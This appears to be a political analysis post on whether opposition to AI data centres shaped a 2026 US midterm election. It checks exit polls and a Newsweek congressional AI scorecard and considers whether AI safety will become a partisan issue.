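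Democratic candidates for the Senate won the national vote by about ten percentage points. Even if all of the 3%, the most committed voters, had switched from Republican to Democrat because of data centres, they would have moved that margin by only about six points. So these voters couldn't have produced the landslide by themselves, though they could have decided a close state. The other voters who called data centres a major factor may have added to the effect, but most of them presumably had several reasons for their choice.

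The CBS exit polls provide one of the best reasons to doubt that AI decided many votes. Most voters who opposed a data centre in their community backed Democrats, but most Republicans also opposed one, and party loyalty kept them voting mainly for Republicans. Trump also influenced votes directly. About four in ten voters in the AP poll said they meant their congressional vote to oppose him, according to EconoTimes' *Four in 10 Voters Said Their Congressional Vote Was Meant to Oppose* (2026), and roughly half called the cost of living and government corruption crucial.

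Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, said in a Newsweek discussion that Greg Abbott in Texas and Josh Shapiro in Pennsylvania had both grown more sceptical of data centres as the election approached. Abbott, a Republican, lost, and Shapiro, a Democrat, won. In this small comparison, turning against data centres was evidently not enough for a Republican to win that year.

Campaigning on data centres may even have hurt Democrats. Reason reports an analysis in which Democrats who led their advertising with data centres tended to do worse than those who didn't. Its explanation is that candidates of both parties had turned against data centres, so a Democrat could no longer stand out by opposing them. Another possibility is that Democrats ran these ads more often in Republican areas, where they needed to win over farmers and would have done worse anyway. Comparing districts with similar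 past results would show which explanation is right.

The local ballot measures avoid most of these problems, because a voter could reject a data centre and still support any party. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, said in the same discussion that there was little difference between Democrats and Republicans in the places that restricted data centres. The measures are therefore good evidence that people voted against data centres, but they did not cover how companies test their models.

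### Recounting Newsweek's scorecard

Newsweek used votes and public statements to rate every member of Congress on AI from 1 (sceptic) to 5 ("booster"). After the election, it concluded that the members most in favour of accelerating AI were the most likely to lose, but the count behind this conclusion contains mistakes.

Newsweek wrote that two of the five Republican senators who lost, "or 60 percent", had booster scores. Two out of five is 40%. The figure reaches 60% only by adding Darline Graham, whom Newsweek included because of the money spent on her, not her score. Newsweek also named Ashley Hinson of Iowa and Jon Husted as boosters who had lost Senate races, but Hinson was a House member running for an open seat. That leaves Husted as the only defeated senator Newsweek named as a booster, and one out of four or five is too few to support any conclusion.

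The House figures are consistent with each other. Newsweek counted 15 defeated House Republicans and named 13 of them, or 87%, as boosters. It published this the day after the election, when officials were still counting votes, so the final list of defeated Republicans is probably longer.

More importantly, 87% means little without knowing how many House Republicans were boosters to begin with. If the election had removed 15 House Republicans at random, the chance that at least 13 were boosters would be about 0.4% if half of all House Republicans were boosters, which would make the result striking, but about 40% if four-fifths were, which would make it unremarkable. The article doesn't give this share, although Newsweek could calculate it from its own scorecard.

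Party and district also affect who loses. Republicans in swing districts lose in a strong Democratic year whatever they think of AI, while Democrats who like AI mostly keep their seats, so the count mainly shows that Republicans lost. A fair test, which no one has done yet, would compare Republicans with high and low scores in equally competitive districts.

### Will data centres make safety a party issue?

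The scorecard is more useful for comparing the parties. Republicans and Democrats in Congress had similar average positions on safety, jobs and the economy, regulation, and national security. They differed widely on data centres, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97 on the five-point scale.

Democrats have just won while campaigning against data centres, so they will probably do it again, and Trump keeps defending these projects. In August he wrote that communities would reject data centres only if they wanted to be "backwards and poor". A Republican who comes to see hostility to AI as a Democratic cause might then reject a frontier safety bill without looking closely at it. The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill makes this easier because it combines a construction ban with a demand for safety laws. Something similar happened with climate change. Both presidential candidates in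 2008 promised to cap greenhouse gas emissions, but two years later the main Senate bill to do so had no Republican sponsor.

Voters already differ by party, though less than their representatives do. The Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers* describes a July poll for Politico in which 53% of Kamala Harris voters and 33% of Trump voters opposed a data centre within three miles of their home. Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* found much higher opposition in April but a similar gap, with 73% to 76% of Democrats and 53% to 55% of Republicans against local construction.

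But Republicans were becoming more hostile too. In Change Research's polling, support for building data centres nationally fell from 56% in December 2025 to between 47% and 52% in April among Republican-leaning voters, and from 33% to about 24% among Democrats. Brookings' *why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* describes a Washington Post study of candidates' online posts, which found that both parties had turned negative since 2024 and that Republicans were the more negative. The scorecard and the Post study may differ because the scorecard covers sitting members' past votes, while the study includes challengers trying to win over angry voters.

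Rural opposition to data centers brings together people who rarely cooperate. Levy (2026), in *Here's all the ways that data center controversies have transformed the midterm*, reports that conservative ranchers and left-leaning environmental groups share worries about water and farmland. In New Mexico, a Republican candidate for county commissioner spoke for farmers who feared losing water to a $165 billion complex that Oracle and OpenAI are building.

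It's also unclear whether voters see this as a Democratic issue. Before the election, a Rainey Center poll found that they trusted the two parties equally on data centres, at 38% each, and almost equally on AI. A Hart Research poll of voters in battleground areas for the campaign group Climate Power gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on data centres, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026). Months of Democratic advertising may have created that advantage, but Climate Power also had an interest in finding one.

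I think the data centre issue is more likely to become less partisan than to make AI safety partisan too. Republicans in Congress now have to choose between the president's position and that of most of their own voters, and the defeats in Ohio and South Carolina will push them towards the voters. Both super PAC networks also fund both parties, so neither wants its position to be tied to only one party.

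However, the closeness of the parties on safety is only weak evidence that they agree. Many members of Congress have never voted on frontier AI or said much about it. If Newsweek gave them scores near the middle, the averages would be close because the parties had not yet taken positions. The parties could still move apart once a serious bill reaches the floor, particularly if it is presented as the Democrats' answer to Trump. A useful early sign will be whether Republicans still sponsor the FRONTIER Act when a new version is introduced in the next Congress.

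### What the winners have proposed since

Two days after the election, Crowley told the Associated Press that as governor of Wisconsin he might propose requiring developers to disclose more about their water and energy use, show that a community supported a project, and keep energy costs from falling on households and taxpayers. None of these requirements addresses severe risk. On the same day, OpenAI published new commitments to the communities where it builds and asked policymakers for "clear rules for how the industry builds." A company that wants to avoid rules on its models has good reason to welcome a debate about construction.

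The main exception is Representative Trahan's tougher version of the FRONTIER Act, but the election result strengthened a plan she was already working on.

Other calls for safety rules have come from people who hold no office. In the Newsweek discussion, Nick Penniman, who runs the political reform group Issue One, wanted a federal agency that could evaluate AI systems before companies deploy them. Persily said existing liability law would be inadequate for existential risk and suggested pre-release testing and incident reporting.

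Voters would probably accept measures like these. When Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, people placed AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies, even though almost nobody had voted because of AI. But because the wish for a crackdown is general, politicians can choose what to target, and a rule about electricity bills is easier to explain than one about evaluating models.

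The election may affect safety more through the states. California, New York and Illinois all had Democratic governors and legislatures when they passed their frontier laws, and Democrats have now also won full control of the governments of Wisconsin, Minnesota, Pennsylvania, Nevada and Michigan. Any of them could copy the Illinois audits. In Wisconsin, Crowley could sign such a law if the legislature passed one, but it was not among the ideas he listed.
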